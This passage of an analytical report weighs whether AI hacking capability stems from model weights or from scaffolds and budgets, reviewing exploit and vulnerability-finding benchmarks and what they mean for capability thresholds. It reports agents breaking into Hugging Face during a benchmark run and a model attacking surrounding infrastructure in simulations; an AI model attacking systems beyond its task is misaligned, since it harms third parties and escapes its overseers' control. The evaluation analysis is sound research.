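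Lee and Brumley also ran GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's Codex, which allows a rough comparison between changing the scaffold and changing the model. Codex increased the number of flaws on which GPT-5.5 gained partial control inside the sandbox from 13 to 20, at a fifth of the cost per attempt. It also increased the number of full exploits from 0 to 1. (Cheng and colleagues, writing a week later, mention a leaderboard entry with two full exploits, also in a proprietary scaffold.) Replacing GPT-5.5 with Mythos Preview in the plain scaffold increased the same two counts from 13 to 35 and from 0 to 18. The better scaffold therefore gave about a third of the better model's gain in partial control, but very little of its gain in full exploits.

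This comparison has limits. Only GPT-5.5 ran in a second scaffold, Codex, which is a general coding tool not designed for writing exploits. A shared scaffold may also suit some models better than others. The reminders helped GPT-5.5 reach the middle stage on 22 flaws instead of 13, but Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 16 to 8, partly because technical failures ended more of its attempts early. Qwen3.7-Max did better in Anthropic's scaffold than in Alibaba's, so even a developer can't always predict which scaffold will suit its model. Still, a poor choice of scaffold is very unlikely to explain why eight models from six companies never succeeded while a ninth succeeded 18 times.

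Memorisation is another possible explanation, since the flaws and some exploits for them are public. The checks changed V8's memory layout between runs, which defeated 429 submissions that had a fixed address copied into them. Lee and Brumley think the models recalled general techniques, as a human expert would, but they don't claim to have ruled out memorisation.

### How much the budget explains

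Budget is a third variable, alongside the model and the scaffold. Lee and Brumley limited turns because a spending limit would penalise expensive models and a time limit would penalise models on slow servers. Under the same turn limit, an attempt by Mythos Preview still cost four times as much as one by GPT-5.5 and about seven times as much as one by Opus 4.7.

Lee and Brumley argue that a larger budget would not have closed the gap. They say that each stage takes roughly ten times as many turns as the one before, but their figures for Mythos Preview don't fit this. On its successful attempts, it typically had control inside the sandbox by turn 60 and a full exploit between turns 110 and 200. Their better argument is that if the weaker models had failed for lack of turns, most of the failures should have come at the 300-turn limit, and they didn't. Reminding the weaker models to continue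 didn't get any of them to a full exploit either.

That is good evidence about the effect of longer attempts. But an attacker could restart a weak model hundreds of times on one flaw, and three attempts are too few to show whether the model would eventually succeed.

### Newer models on the same tests

ExploitBench was a useful test for only a few months. Penligent's *GPT-5.6 vs Claude Mythos for Cybersecurity* quotes scores of 74.2% for Mythos Preview, 78% for its successor Mythos 5 and 73.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol. These percentages seem to measure average progress through the benchmark's 16 steps, since Mythos Preview fully exploited only about half the flaws. OpenAI's September 2026 launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists 100% for Astra, 78.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 70% for Claude Opus 5. GPT-5.6 Sol's score differs by five points between the two sources, so a gap of a few points between models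 probably means little.

In May, Cheng and colleagues expected models at Mythos Preview's level to be widely available within 6 to 12 months. By September, GPT-5.6 Sol roughly matched Mythos Preview on this test, and OpenAI reported that it needed about a third as many output tokens. A new model can therefore quickly exceed a ceiling set by an earlier model's weights.

OpenAI's second version of the test, built from 20 serious V8 flaws disclosed between June and August 2026, is more informative about the latest models. In the launch announcement, Astra scored 39.0%, somewhat above the system card's figure, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 5.5%. Astra's score is at least five times Sol's on either figure. Astra also used far fewer output tokens, so a larger token budget can't explain its lead.

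### Firefox and ExploitGym

An earlier test on another browser showed a similar jump. Opus 4.6 turned flaws in Firefox's JavaScript engine into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times when Anthropic repeated the experiment. Anthropic's figures are counts rather than success rates, but a difference in the number of attempts is unlikely to explain a ratio of 90 to 1.

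Anthropic's test on smart contracts, which are programs that hold and move cryptocurrency, shows a smaller gap. In simulation, Mythos Preview stole $35 million, about $15 million more than the next best Claude model. It led largely because it was the only model to exploit all 12 contracts in the updated test. With so few contracts, a single valuable one can change the total substantially.

ExploitGym is a much larger test, with 898 patched flaws from V8, the Linux kernel and ordinary programs. Cheng and colleagues report that Mythos Preview exploited 157 of them, GPT-5.5 exploited 120 and Opus 4.6 exploited 15. It is a weaker test of the model's contribution, though, because each model ran in its developer's own scaffold. This matters most for comparisons between companies, and Mythos Preview's lead over GPT-5.5 could come from Claude Code as much as from the model. Mythos Preview and Opus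 4.6 both ran in Claude Code, so the scaffold is unlikely to explain the gap between them.

ExploitGym has other weaknesses that affect every comparison. It stops each attempt after two hours, so a model on slow servers gets fewer turns. Lee and Brumley note that turns varied about eightfold between models. The standard version also switches off defences such as V8's sandbox, the barrier that stopped most models in ExploitBench. A model can also succeed by exploiting a flaw other than the intended one. Mythos Preview did so in a further 69 tasks, which an AI judge excluded from the 157.

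OpenAI agents were running ExploitGym when they broke into Hugging Face. When OpenAI later simulated this situation, GPT-5.6 Sol without its safeguards tried to attack the surrounding infrastructure in 56% of tests, while Astra never did. Testers therefore need to check what a model attacked as well as whether it succeeded.

Newer models score higher. OpenAI's launch announcement gives Astra 42.4%, Claude Fable 5.1 30.4%, GPT-5.6 Sol 30.3% and Opus 5 22.0%. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders* (2026) reports 48.5% for GPT-6 Cyber, a version of Astra that OpenAI trained further for security work, compared with 32.1% for GPT-5.6 Cyber. The benchmark's creators told Epoch AI that, in its standard version, probably only 60–70% of the flaws allow a full exploit. If OpenAI used that version, GPT-6 Cyber solved roughly three quarters of the solvable tasks.

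### One pipeline, two models and the Linux kernel

ExploitBench and ExploitGym both give the model a known flaw. In OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root*, published in November 2026, an automated pipeline also had to find the flaws. It searched the Linux kernel for privilege-escalation flaws, which let someone with an ordinary account take full control of a machine. In *OpenAI Just Found Nearly 1,000 Ways To Gain Root Access In Linux*, Leong (2026) writes that some agents chose which parts of the code to examine and others looked there for mistakes. Further agents confirmed the flaws on isolated virtual machines, tried to exploit them and drafted patches.

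OpenAI's pipeline identified 2,308 suspected flaws and reproduced 1,724 of them. It produced working exploits for 948 distinct flaws on a standard version of Linux with its protections on, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI generates 948 root exploits on Linux for US$ 1.2 million* (2026). OpenAI had done a similar run in July with GPT-5.6 Sol, and Bot Mutiny reports that both runs used the same scaffold.

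| | July 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Cyber |
| Distinct flaws exploited | 166 | 948 |
| Cost at OpenAI's prices | $513,690 | $1.21 million |
| Cost per flaw | About $3,090 | About $1,280 |

The newer model exploited 5.7 times as many flaws, but OpenAI also spent 2.4 times as much. At the same rate per dollar, GPT-5.6 Sol would have exploited about 390 flaws for $1.21 million. It would probably have exploited fewer, because the easiest flaws tend to come first and the kernel had received three more months of fixes by October. So the newer model did at least 2.4 times as well for the same money. That is a large improvement, though much smaller than the headline figures suggest. The comparison also depends on OpenAI's prices, which may not reflect how much computing each model used.

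Some of the exploits also suggest that the improvement came from the model. OpenAI examined a sample of 166 and identified at least ten techniques that were new to the outside experts it consulted. If those experts are representative, the pipeline's designers probably did not build these techniques into it.

This study is less useful for separating discovery from exploit development. Radar Digital gives only the final count for July, so the newer model might have found more flaws, exploited a larger share of them, or both. Both runs also used the same pipeline, so they can't show how much the pipeline contributed. To measure that, OpenAI would have to run the same model in a simpler setup.

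### Attacks on simulated networks

A real attack usually involves many steps across several machines. AISI built a simulated company network called "The Last Ones", in which a complete takeover requires 32 steps and would take a human expert an estimated 20 hours. In AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, Mythos Preview completed 22 steps on average and took over the whole network in 3 of 10 attempts. Opus 4.6, the next best model, averaged 16 steps and never took over the whole network. AISI doesn't describe the scaffold in its summary, so this comparison may not be as well controlled as ExploitBench.

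The difference between 22 steps and 16 is far smaller than the differences in exploit development. The token budget also matters more clearly here. AISI let the models use up to 100 million tokens. Mythos Preview was still making progress when it reached that limit, and AISI expects it would have gone further with more. Someone with enough money could probably make up part of the difference between two models by buying more tokens, so the 16 and the 22 measure each model's performance only at this budget.

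On a second network, "Cooling Tower", Mythos Preview at first failed to finish. According to Epoch AI, AISI later reported that the version Anthropic gave to selected organisations finished in 3 of 10 attempts, while every other model failed all ten. Neither network had active defenders, and the agents faced no penalty for setting off alarms, so the results are evidence only about poorly defended networks.

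CyScenarioBench, a similar test by Irregular, has results for newer models. Scores are the share of attempts in which a model completed the whole task. Opus 4.8 scored 16.6%, Mythos Preview 29.2% and Mythos 5 36.7%. Irregular confirmed to Epoch AI that scores reported by different developers are comparable. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 27% and Astra 59%.

For FrontierCyber, its test on real software and hardware, Irregular instead reports the success rate in whichever scaffold worked best, according to its *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*. Between GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra, that rate rose from 14% to 63% on easy challenges and from 17% to 39% on hard ones. This method isolates the model's contribution less cleanly than a fixed scaffold does. But it is arguably closer to what a threshold on models ought to measure, because an attacker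 would also pick the scaffold that worked best.

### Why the evidence on discovery is weaker

Epoch AI combined about fifteen cyber tests, mostly of exploit development, into a single index. On that index, Mythos Preview was an estimated seven months ahead of the trend (90% confidence interval 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months). Both leads are real, but their size is uncertain. The index is a useful summary of progress but not a controlled comparison, because it mixes results from different scaffolds and budgets.

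Epoch AI also explains why some people had seen little difference between the two models. Some evaluators had tested an early version of Mythos Preview that was about as good as GPT-5.5, and many older tests were too easy to separate the two models. A threshold on models therefore needs to specify which version of the weights it covers, because two versions with the same name can differ as much as two separate models.

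Epoch AI found no public test of finding flaws in source code that was still hard enough to separate the best models. Counts of newly reported flaws rose when Mythos Preview arrived, but so did spending on the search. GPT-6 Cyber found 81 previously unknown Firefox flaws that Mozilla rated as high severity, but without an older model doing the same search on the same budget, we can't tell how much the newer weights contributed. Small models in strong scaffolds may also be able to find many flaws.

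On SEC-bench Pro, which tests discovery, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 79.1%, close to Astra's 85.4%, but Astra was far ahead at exploiting the newer V8 flaws. This fits the idea that a better model matters more for exploit development than for discovery. However, the comparison is uneven because a model that already scores 79% has little room to improve, and the models were less likely to have memorised the newer V8 flaws.

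Specialised training may not help much with discovery either. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows* describes a test in which agents looked for flaws in a code repository and reported them. GPT-5.6 Cyber did worse than the general-purpose GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI attributes this to GPT-5.6 Cyber's shorter reports, which would mean the models differed more in how they wrote up flaws than in how well they found them.

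A model's skill at developing exploits can still reduce the work of finding flaws. Epoch AI thinks Mythos Preview gives fewer false alarms partly because it can check a suspected flaw by exploiting it. Maintainers then spend less time on false reports, even if the model finds no more real flaws than its predecessors.

### Where the weights appear to set the ceiling

The weights appear to set the upper limit on a system's ability to develop exploits against well-protected software, at least with the scaffolds tried so far. Eight models failed completely at a task that a ninth often completed with the same tools, and a better scaffold improved the results of one of the eight only slightly. On simulated networks, the model clearly matters, but so does the budget, and nobody has shown where a weaker model would stop making progress if its budget kept growing. The evidence doesn't show that the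 weights set the upper limit for finding vulnerabilities.

This counts against premise 2 for OpenAI's Critical threshold, because exploiting hardened software is the task where changing the model made the biggest difference. Rating the model makes good sense for that threshold, but less sense for one that a system could cross mainly by finding many flaws.

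## Results when the model is fixed and the scaffold changes

AISLE, a security company in Prague, has made the best-known case that the system matters more than the model. When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, it presented several old flaws that the model had found in widely used software. Within two days, AISLE's Fort replied in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* that much cheaper models could recognise some of the same flaws, and that "the moat in AI cybersecurity is the system, not the model".

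Fort is the founder and chief scientist of AISLE, which sells a system for finding and repairing flaws. That system is easier to sell if customers don't believe they need Mythos. The Next Web reported that AISLE advertises one product as about ten times as cost-efficient as models like Mythos. However, Fort published his transcripts and the code of one scanner, so outsiders could check part of the argument.

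### Recognising a flaw in isolated code

Fort tested models on two flaws that Anthropic had showcased, one in each of the operating systems FreeBSD and OpenBSD. He extracted the function containing each flaw and asked eight inexpensive models, most of them open-weight, about it in a single prompt, without tools. All eight found the FreeBSD flaw, where the program copies data into a space too small for it. Only GPT-OSS-120b fully worked out the OpenBSD flaw, which depends on very large numbers wrapping around.

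Fort acknowledges that a model shown the right function doesn't have to search for it. Some of his prompts also hinted at what to look for, and he calls the results an upper bound on what the same models would achieve in a fully autonomous scan.

A second weakness emerged after publication, when a reader gave GPT-OSS-20b the repaired FreeBSD function and it still reported a flaw. Fort then ran the repaired code through his other models. Of the six he tested three times each, three called the code vulnerable every time, and only GPT-OSS-120b got it right every time. The models had described the original flaw accurately, so they weren't just guessing, but a tool that still reports a flaw after the repair is not much use to someone with thousands of functions to check.

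### Whether a system can do the narrowing

Fort answers the first objection by arguing that a good scaffold narrows the search by itself. Fort's follow-up, *System Over Model*, tested this with nano-analyzer, a scanner of about 1,700 lines. For each file in a program, a model first writes a short security briefing. In a second call, it uses the briefing to look for flaws. In further calls, it challenges each finding over several rounds and can search the rest of the code for evidence. The scanner never runs the program. It gives the model every file, so the model never decides where to look next.

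Fort ran six models on the whole 1,653-line file that contained the FreeBSD flaw, both before and after the repair. Three of those models were also in the earlier test, so we can compare the two setups. The table shows how many of three runs gave the right answer.

| Model | Single prompt, function only: flawed code | Single prompt, function only: repaired code | Scanner, whole file: flawed code | Scanner, whole file: repaired code |
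|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20b | 3 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| Qwen3 32B | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| GPT-OSS-120b | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

GPT-OSS-20b flagged everything without the scanner but could usually tell the two versions apart with it, even though it then had a whole file to read. Qwen3 32B did worse in the scanner. Each cell has only three runs, so one lucky or unlucky answer changes the result a lot, and the scanner's prompts may simply make models flag less. Still, GPT-OSS-20b is an example of the same weights giving much better answers in a better scaffold.

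Semgrep, which also sells code-scanning software, tested the objection more directly in *Needles and haystacks* (2026). It asked five models to find the vulnerability in the same two cases, first with the whole file and then with only the function, and ran each test eight times. The table shows how often three leading commercial models of the time identified the right vulnerability, at least in part, as their main finding.

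| Model | OpenBSD, whole file | OpenBSD, function only | FreeBSD, whole file | FreeBSD, function only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0 | 8 | 2 | 8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8 |

In its own summary, Semgrep uses a stricter standard, counting an answer as correct only if it includes every element of the flaw. By either standard, narrowing the search greatly improved the results. Opus 4.6 went from never naming the OpenBSD flaw to describing most of it every time.

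Semgrep knew which function to extract, but a scaffold would not have that information. It could submit every function in turn, but then the model would also have to judge all the harmless ones correctly, which Fort's small models did badly.

In Semgrep's test, GPT-5.4 correctly identified the FreeBSD flaw in 2 of 8 runs when given the whole file and a plain request. In Fort's test, which also used the whole file but ran the model in AISLE's scanner, it succeeded in 3 of 3. Semgrep required the flaw to be the main finding, while Fort probably accepted it anywhere among the findings. The comparison still supports Fort's claim that a scaffold can do the narrowing, at least for this flaw. Fort did not report the same test for the harder OpenBSD flaw.

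Fort also tested the scanner on 15 flaws that AISLE's main system had found in OpenSSL. The models reliably detected only a handful, and some of the flaws were not detected by any model.

### False alarms in a larger search

Fort next ran the scanner on the whole FreeBSD kernel, about 35,000 files and 7.5 million lines, using GPT-5.4-nano, OpenAI's cheapest model at the time. Hundreds of findings passed the automatic checks, and he reviewed the 30 to 40 with the highest confidence scores with help from coding assistants. FreeBSD's maintainer for the affected code confirmed one bug, and Fort counts a second in the same code as confirmed. He also reported a memory-safety bug about 26 years old, whose severity the FreeBSD security team was still assessing. All of this, plus a scan of OpenBSD and the tests above, cost less than $100 in model calls.

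That is cheap, but the $100 doesn't include the time Fort spent on review. He also doesn't name the coding assistants, which may have run on much stronger models than the scanner. If so, the small model narrowed the search and a larger one was used for some of the judging.

An outside test shows how much the review can matter. *System Over Model, Tested* (clearbluejar) describes running AISLE's scanner on about 50 FreeBSD files with two open-weight models, GPT-OSS-20b and Gemma 4 31B. Both models seemed to miss the showcased flaw, but GPT-OSS-20b had found it and then supported it in only one of three review rounds. Gemma invented a safety check that the code doesn't contain.

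Repeat runs gave different results. Gemma found the flaw in all 17 repeat scans of the file, and GPT-OSS-20b's finding survived review in 11 of 14 repeat tries. A single run can therefore make a capable model look incapable, which is a reason to distrust any comparison based on one run per scaffold.

False alarms were a more persistent problem. Gemma's first run produced 30 findings, and when clearbluejar read them all against the source code, exactly one was a real defect. At that rate, all 35,000 files in the kernel would produce about 21,000 findings. (Fort's scan produced only hundreds, so the rate clearly varies with the model and the code.)

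clearbluejar then added one more stage, which asked the same model whether an attacker could actually reach each suspected flaw. It cut Gemma's 30 findings to 5 and GPT-OSS-20b's 21 to 4. Given the showcased flaw separately, the new stage kept it in five runs out of five. This is one of the cleanest comparisons available, since only the scaffold changed. However, clearbluejar doesn't say whether the one real defect among Gemma's 30 findings survived the cut. A filter that removes 25 findings is an improvement only if it keeps the real ones.

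### Nine flaws with no hints

Fort and Semgrep both concentrated on two famous flaws. *Will It Mythos?* (swelljoe, 2026) was broader, testing other models on nine flaws that Mythos had found. The details of these flaws probably became public after the other models' training data ended. Swelljoe told the models which file to examine but not what to look for, and let them read the rest of the code. Each model had one run per flaw, apart from a few reruns after technical failures.

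The best models that completed the test found four of the nine flaws. They included GPT-5.5 and MiMo, a much cheaper Chinese model. Gemma 4 also found four, but only with extra attempts after its server crashed. It found one of them, a hard flaw that only Opus had found until then, while swelljoe was trying to fix the server problem.

The score of four out of nine is weaker evidence than it seems against the view that other models can do what Mythos does, because swelljoe chose the flaws on the basis that Mythos had found them. Mythos would therefore score nine out of nine by construction, but nobody knows how many it would find in a single run per file. A fairer test would include flaws that other systems found and Mythos missed.

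swelljoe also compared scaffolds. At first, every model ran both in a basic scaffold and in a full coding agent, either its developer's own or Claude Code. No model did better in the full agent, a couple did worse, and the agents consistently cost more. This is evidence against a simple version of premise 2, in which more software around the model always means more capability.

This result can be reconciled with the others. The AISLE scanner and clearbluejar's extra stage narrowed the search or checked the findings, while a general coding agent gives the model more tools but doesn't necessarily do either. The tasks also differed. Qwen3.7-Max, which did much better in Claude Code than in other scaffolds, had to write working inputs, while swelljoe's models had to recognise and describe a flaw. Software that lets a model try things out probably helps more with writing inputs than with recognising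 and describing flaws.

### AISLE's system against Mythos on real software

AISLE makes a larger claim about its commercial system, which is much more elaborate than nano-analyzer. In June 2026, Fort argued in *"Mythos" at Home, and It's Called AISLE* that the system matches Mythos at finding zero-days and sometimes beats it. He explicitly does not claim it matches Mythos at writing exploits.

His evidence is the public record of who reported which flaws. FreeBSD credited Anthropic with three flaws and AISLE with three in the same release cycle, and AISLE found its three after Anthropic's showcased flaw had a fix. In its April release, OpenSSL credited AISLE with five flaws and Anthropic with one, which AISLE had reported 63 days earlier. AISLE found 20 of the 23 flaws disclosed over three OpenSSL releases.

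The maintainers confirmed that these flaws are real, so finding them is better evidence of practical ability than any test on a known flaw. It is weaker evidence about scaffolds, because the model wasn't fixed. Axios' *Companies don't need advanced AI to defend against AI-powered hacks* (2026) reported that AISLE combines proprietary models with open ones that it has trained further on its own security expertise. Some of AISLE's advantage could therefore come from its models' weights rather than its scaffold.

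People were also part of the system. According to *AISLE matches Anthropic Mythos on FreeBSD zero-days*, also by Fort, the AISLE researcher Joshua Rogers used the company's system to find its three FreeBSD flaws, and Nicholas Carlini used Claude to find Anthropic's. The public record doesn't show how much time or money either side spent, so the two could have found three flaws each despite quite different abilities. Their effort on OpenSSL may also have differed, because AISLE had worked on it since 2025 and Anthropic may have examined only part of it.

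### What happened with curl

The maintainers of curl, a data transfer tool that runs on billions of devices, have handled reports from both systems. Daniel Stenberg, its lead developer, had accepted an offer of access to Mythos, but someone else ran the scan and sent him the report. His team accepted only one of the five reported vulnerabilities, according to Stenberg's *curl up 2026 summary* (2026). Of the other four, three were false positives and one was an ordinary bug, although Epoch AI counts all four as false positives.

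Stenberg saw no evidence that Mythos found more advanced problems than earlier tools. Those tools, mainly AISLE, Zeropath and OpenAI's Codex Security, had led to 200 to 300 fixes over the previous eight to ten months, perhaps a dozen or more of them for confirmed vulnerabilities. He accepted that the earlier tools had an easier job, because there were more simple bugs left to find when they were used.

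Curl probably still had a number of vulnerabilities left to find when Mythos scanned it. AISLE and other organisations examined the code again after that scan. The next release fixed 18 vulnerabilities, one of them 25 years old, and AISLE had found six of the 18, according to *Curl Fixes a 25-Year-Old Bug in Its Largest CVE Release Yet* (Paganini, 2026). So a system built partly on weaker models found several flaws that one scan with a stronger model had missed.

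It was only one scan, however, and Stenberg doesn't describe the scaffold or the budget. The missed flaws may reflect how someone used Mythos more than what the model could do. If so, the result would support premise 2 but would be weak evidence of the model's limits.

In November, Anthropic's OSS Scanner, a free service for open-source projects, sent curl 45 more claimed vulnerabilities. Stenberg reported that the team confirmed five, all of low severity, and classed 36 as ordinary bugs. Three others weren't bugs, and following the advice in the last would have introduced the flaw it described. The team had recently raised its standard for what counts as a vulnerability, which lowered the number confirmed. Stenberg doesn't think Anthropic says which model the service uses, so it's unclear whether a better model, a better scaffold or a longer search led to the five findings.

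### How much scaffold a strong model needs

Anthropic's own search with Mythos Preview used a fairly simple scaffold. By Fort's account, the model first rated each file from 1 to 5 for how likely it was to contain interesting bugs. Many copies of the model then worked in parallel, each on a different file, starting with the highest-rated. They could run the program with a memory checker to test suspected bugs, and a final step filtered the results. If results depended mostly on the scaffold, we would expect the best ones to come from the most elaborate scaffolds.

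Fort presents this as proof that even Mythos needed a system, and he's right that it had help. The system gave it an order of search, a way to run the code and a check on its answers, but left most of the difficult decisions to the model. Much of nano-analyzer, by contrast, compensates for a weak model. GPT-5.4-nano could notice a suspicious pattern spread over four functions, but it couldn't reliably produce a correctly formatted list, so Fort had to write a lot of code just to read its output.

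A stronger model makes that sort of software unnecessary, but it doesn't remove the need to run the program or check the findings. Those steps may even become more valuable, because a stronger model can make better use of what it learns from a failed attempt.

### Substitution or multiplication

A scaffold could raise a system's capability in two ways. It might substitute for model strength, so that weak models gain the most and the gap between weak and strong ones shrinks. Or it might multiply model strength. If a scaffold doubled every model's success rate, a model that never succeeded would gain nothing, one that succeeded 10% of the time would reach 20%, and one that succeeded 40% of the time would reach 80%. The gap between the latter two would grow from 30 points to 60.

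The simplest thing a scaffold can do is try again. If a model finds a flaw with probability p on each try, and the tries are independent, then:

```
chance of finding it in n tries = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ
```

A model with a one-in-three chance of success on each try succeeds at least once in five tries 87% of the time, and one with a two-in-three chance does so 99.6% of the time. The gap falls from 33 points to 13, so repeated tries can partly make up for a weaker model. Repetition doesn't help a model whose chance is zero, or one that makes the same mistake every time, as Gemini 3.1 Pro did with the OpenBSD function. More tries also produce more false alarms, so the system needs a good way to discard them.

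Discovery mostly fits the substitution hypothesis. Small models had a reasonable chance of noticing the FreeBSD flaw, they were cheap enough to run on every file, and an extra review stage removed most of the false alarms. GPT-OSS-20b gained a lot from AISLE's scanner, while GPT-OSS-120b had already answered everything correctly, so it could not improve. For the OpenBSD flaw and most of the 15 OpenSSL flaws, however, the cheap models' chance of success was apparently too low for a simple scaffold to compensate.

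These tests also used models from spring 2026 or earlier. Newer small models may detect subtler flaws, which would improve results with the same scaffolds, but nobody seems to have repeated the comparisons with these models.

Exploit development doesn't fit the idea that a better scaffold can substitute for a better model. On ExploitBench, a better scaffold barely increased GPT-5.5's number of full exploits, while Mythos Preview achieved many with the plain scaffold. The small models Fort tested could discuss exploitation sensibly, but when he asked how they would overcome the main practical obstacle in the FreeBSD case, none found Mythos Preview's solution. Several suggested other solutions, which nobody tested. Fort expects that real tools would narrow the gap, which is plausible, but his experiments didn't test this.

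Changing the model has changed results in cases where changing the scaffold did not. Willison (2026) quotes results from Anthropic's September test on 100 exploitation tasks. The Chinese model GLM-5.3 took full control of a program's execution in 4% of trials, and Mythos Preview did so in 6%. GLM-5.3's predecessor, GLM-5.2, never succeeded, and neither did Opus 4.6.

These results are easier to explain if a scaffold multiplies a model's capability, because a model with none would gain nothing. The evidence for this is incomplete, however. If it's true, a better scaffold should also help strong models more than weak ones, but ExploitBench can't test that because it ran only GPT-5.5 in a second scaffold. It's also possible that nobody has yet built the right scaffold for weak models.

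Attacks on whole networks may fall somewhere in between. The scaffold greatly affected GPT-5's results on the university network, but a weaker model might have gained more or less from a better scaffold.

If scaffolding can substitute for model capability in finding flaws, someone could build a very good flaw-finding system from unremarkable models, none of which would need to come close to OpenAI's High threshold. The whole system might not cross that threshold either, unless someone added a model or a person able to turn the flaws into working exploits.

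## Whether testing a model can account for scaffolds built later

Premise 3 is that testing a model before release doesn't capture the ability that lies in the system around it. Supporters of model thresholds have a good reply. Developers test a model inside a scaffold, and if they choose the best scaffold available, the score already includes whatever the scaffold adds. Stated exactly, this reply defines a model's capability as the best performance that any reachable system could get from it:

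```
C(m) = max P(m, s, b), over all scaffolds s in S
```

The model m is one fixed set of weights. S is the set of scaffolds, including their tools, that an attacker could build or obtain, and s is any one of them. The budget b is the compute each attempt may use, such as 50 million tokens. P is performance, such as the share of a set of hacking tasks the model completes in scaffold s within budget b. C(m) is the highest value of P across all scaffolds in S. If a model completes 20% of the tasks in one scaffold and 35% in another, and nobody could build a better one, C(m) is 35%.

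This explains Qwen3.7-Max's results on SWE-Test, where it passed 30% of the tasks in Claude Code and none in Terminus 2. The model can pass at least 30% of those tasks, and it scored zero in Terminus 2 only because that scaffold suited it so badly.

But C(m) depends on more than the weights. S grows as people write better scaffolds, and attackers can afford a larger b as computing gets cheaper, so a model's capability can rise long after its developer stops training it. Testers can try only some of the scaffolds in S, so their score is a lower bound on C(m), unless a lucky run inflates it. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers report AI capabilities, argues that a capability claim that doesn't explain how the capability was elicited is "really just a claim about a testing configuration".

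Researchers have known about this problem for years. In 2023, Davidson and colleagues surveyed "post-training enhancements", such as tools, prompting methods and scaffolds, and estimated that most of them raised benchmark scores by more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have. METR's 2024 testing protocol included guidance on allowing for elicitation gaps. The definition therefore answers premise 3 in principle, and the dispute is about how close testers can get to C(m).

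### When a safety margin is enough

The simplest protection is a safety margin, which means adding safeguards once a model's tested score comes within some distance of the threshold. Suppose, hypothetically, that the threshold is 50% on a set of hacking tasks and a model scores 35% before release. A scaffold built a year later might add 10 points, which would leave the model below the threshold, or 20 points, which would put it above.

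| Safety margin | Tested score at which safeguards start | Decision at 35% | Outcome if the model later reaches 45% | Outcome if the model later reaches 55% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | No extra safeguards | Correct | Crosses the threshold without safeguards |
| 10 points | 40% | No extra safeguards | Correct | Crosses the threshold without safeguards |
| 20 points | 30% | Extra safeguards | Safeguards weren't needed | Correct |

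If the margin is at least as large as the gain from later scaffolds, any model that crosses the threshold will already have safeguards. A smaller margin works only for models that happened to score well below the threshold. But a large margin also restricts some models that never needed it, and those restrictions can block defensive work.

Margins are harder to set in practice. If the test has 40 tasks and the model tries each one once, a score of 35% has a standard error of about 7.5 points. Chance alone could account for half the distance to the threshold, even if nobody improves the scaffold.

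A margin in percentage points also assumes that a new scaffold adds the same amount to every model's score. If scaffolds multiply a model's ability, as the exploit-development results suggest they might, a scaffold that raises a weak model's score from 10% to 15% would raise this model's score from 35% to 52.5%. The margin also has to cover every kind of improvement at once, because an attacker with a better scaffold can buy more computing power too.

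### Measured gaps

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, provides the clearest measurement of how much a better scaffold can improve a model's hacking. AISI's researchers spent two weeks improving the scaffold around one leading model by revising its instructions, its command-line tool and the way it handled long tasks. The model's success rate on AISI's cyber tasks was nearly 10 percentage points higher than with their previous best scaffold. It also reached a 25% success rate with about 13% of the tokens it needed with an unoptimised scaffold.

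AISI employs specialists in this work, so other testers may well miss at least as much. However, it is unclear from AISI's description whether the researchers measured the gain on the same tasks they had used to improve the scaffold. If they did, some of the 10 points may come from fitting the scaffold to those tasks.

Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, found a larger gap. They asked how much an attacker could improve an AI agent with a small, fixed amount of computing and no outside help. For less than $36, success on one benchmark rose by more than 23 percentage points from a baseline of 58%, a relative increase of more than 40%.

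That improvement would exceed even the 20-point margin in the example. But the tasks came from a competition for high school students, and the model was a fairly small open-weight one. The improved agent could also retry tasks, while the baseline counted only single attempts. The result is good evidence that agents can be improved cheaply, but only weak evidence of how much a frontier model would gain.

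Larger token budgets have also produced large gains. AISI normally limits models to 2.5 million tokens per task when it measures progress over time. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, GPT-5.5 always solved five of the six longest tasks in AISI's main set under that limit, but not the sixth. When AISI removed the limit, GPT-5.5 solved the sixth on every attempt.

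AISI also estimates the longest tasks that a model can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long a human expert would need. In AISI's *More compute, more capability*, raising the token budget from 2.5 million to 50 million increased this length for the best models from roughly 2 hours to 14 hours. The 14-hour figure is partly extrapolated, because the longest task in the set takes an expert about 12 hours. On the simulated company network "The Last Ones", no model AISI tested finished with fewer than 30 million tokens.

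Even 50 million tokens may be too few. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave ten models five attempts at each of 71 hacking tasks. All ten were still improving when they reached that limit, but the test for improvement was lenient. It required a rate of only one percentage point per tenfold increase in tokens, which a model with 355 attempts would meet with two extra successes between 25 and 50 million tokens. Stronger evidence is that models solved roughly 8% of tasks only with more than 10 million tokens.

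### What testers say they leave out

AISI's tests understate what models can do. AISI keeps the token limit and uses a simple scaffold so that it can compare models over time, and it writes that this "artificially lowers success rates". Without the token limit, the best models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate the length of task at which they start to fail.

Testing every model with the same scaffold is sensible for tracking progress, but a threshold decision requires estimating C(m), which means giving each model the scaffold that suits it best, even if that makes models harder to compare. A developer that uses a progress benchmark to decide whether a model has crossed a threshold will tend to underestimate the model's capability.

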